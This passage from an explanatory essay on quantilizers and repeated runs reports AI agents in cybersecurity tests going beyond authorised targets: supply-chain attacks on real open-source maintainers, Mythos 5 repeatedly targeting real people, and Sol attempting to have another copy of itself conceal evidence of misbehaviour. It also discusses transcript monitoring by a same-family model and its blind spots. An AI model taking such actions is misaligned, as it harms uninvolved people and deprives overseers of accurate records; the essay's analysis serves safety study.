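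The December test is also a counterexample, because the two Astra models' actions were rare and very effective without being harmful in ways the score didn't measure. The models invented new techniques and repaired their own tools, which few people could have done, but breaking into that network was the task. A mistake in the set-up gave them an easier start than AISI had intended.

OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite ranking. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be right if the models respond differently to different situations, but together they make it hard to claim that the more capable model is simply the more extreme one.

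Comparisons between other models are just as mixed. In late July, AISI ran a cybersecurity test 122 times with seven models and real internet access. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that agents acted against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. Of the 19 actions AISI recorded, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from Sol. The most serious was another supply-chain attack, which failed because a human reviewer rejected the code.

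Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 many times from one point in that incident. It began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that evidence that the target was a real person didn't reduce the rate of attack. But the newer Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of Anthropic's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

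A language model normally draws each piece of text at random, in proportion to probabilities it has learned, so Mythos 5 was already choosing at random in the replays. It usually chose the same attack anyway, because by that point the attack had become its ordinary behaviour. Random choice protects people only when the probabilities come from a source that seldom does harm.

A quantilizer built on one of these models could behave worse than the model itself. Suppose its base distribution is Sol's behaviour in Souly and colleagues' scenarios, with an attack rate of 6.3%, and that attacks always get the highest scores. A quantilizer that draws from the top tenth would attack in 63% of runs. With Astra as the base distribution, it would attack in every run. Human security testers would presumably attack a stranger's project far less often, so a quantilizer that imitated them would be much safer,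 but none of these studies measured the human rate.

### What happens over many runs

If a harmful action has probability p in each run, the chance that it happens at least once in n independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At Sol's rate of 6.3%, the chance over ten runs is about 48%. The table applies the formula to other rates, including an invented rate of one in a thousand for comparison.

| Chance in each run | 2 runs | 10 runs | 50 runs |
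|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (invented) | 0.2% | 1% | 5% |
| 6.3% (Sol) | 12% | 48% | 96% |
| 8.2% (Astra, ten worst scenarios, clearer scope) | 16% | 57% | 99% |
| 29.2% (Astra) | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Sol would get through ten of these runs without an attack about half the time, so a developer who saw that result would learn little from it. The same arithmetic applies to a quantilizer that draws afresh for each task, which is one form of the problem of repeated choices.

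The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Souly and colleagues ran each of their 100 scenarios five times, and some led to attacks much more often than others. At the extreme, a rate of 6.3% could mean that Sol always attacks in 6.3% of scenarios and never in the rest. Ten runs of one randomly chosen scenario would then have only a 6.3% chance of producing an attack, while one run of each of ten randomly chosen scenarios would have a 48% chance. The assumption fails more dangerously when agents share plans, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, because one bad run can lead to hundreds.

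### What is known about systems in use

All the attacks described here happened during tests, usually with safeguards off and often on tasks that seemed impossible by legitimate means. Much less evidence is public about ordinary use. METR says that OpenAI's monitoring of its staff's use of Sol for their own work found incidents, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR doesn't say how often this happened.

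Newspapers report dramatic incidents and leave out the runs in which an agent finishes its work uneventfully. Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity incidents gives some idea of how many such runs there are. Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. It could have missed harmful actions that left no sign of internet access, and Claude was reviewing models from its own family.

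OpenAI reports that in realistic tests of web browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. Those tests are more like what most customers do than cybersecurity challenges are. But they come from the company that sells the model, and they can't rule out rare failures across millions of runs.

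Developers have responded to the incidents mainly by limiting agents' access and changing their training. In an October 2026 news article about recent incidents, Kumari describes measures at four companies. Anthropic is studying how training could make a model change course when it recognises possible harm, and OpenAI has published advice on restricting and monitoring agents. Meta will require independent checks that its test environments are isolated, while Nvidia proposes software and hardware that enforce limits from outside the model. Kumari does not include random choice from a top band of actions among these measures, but the article is not a complete record of what developers do.
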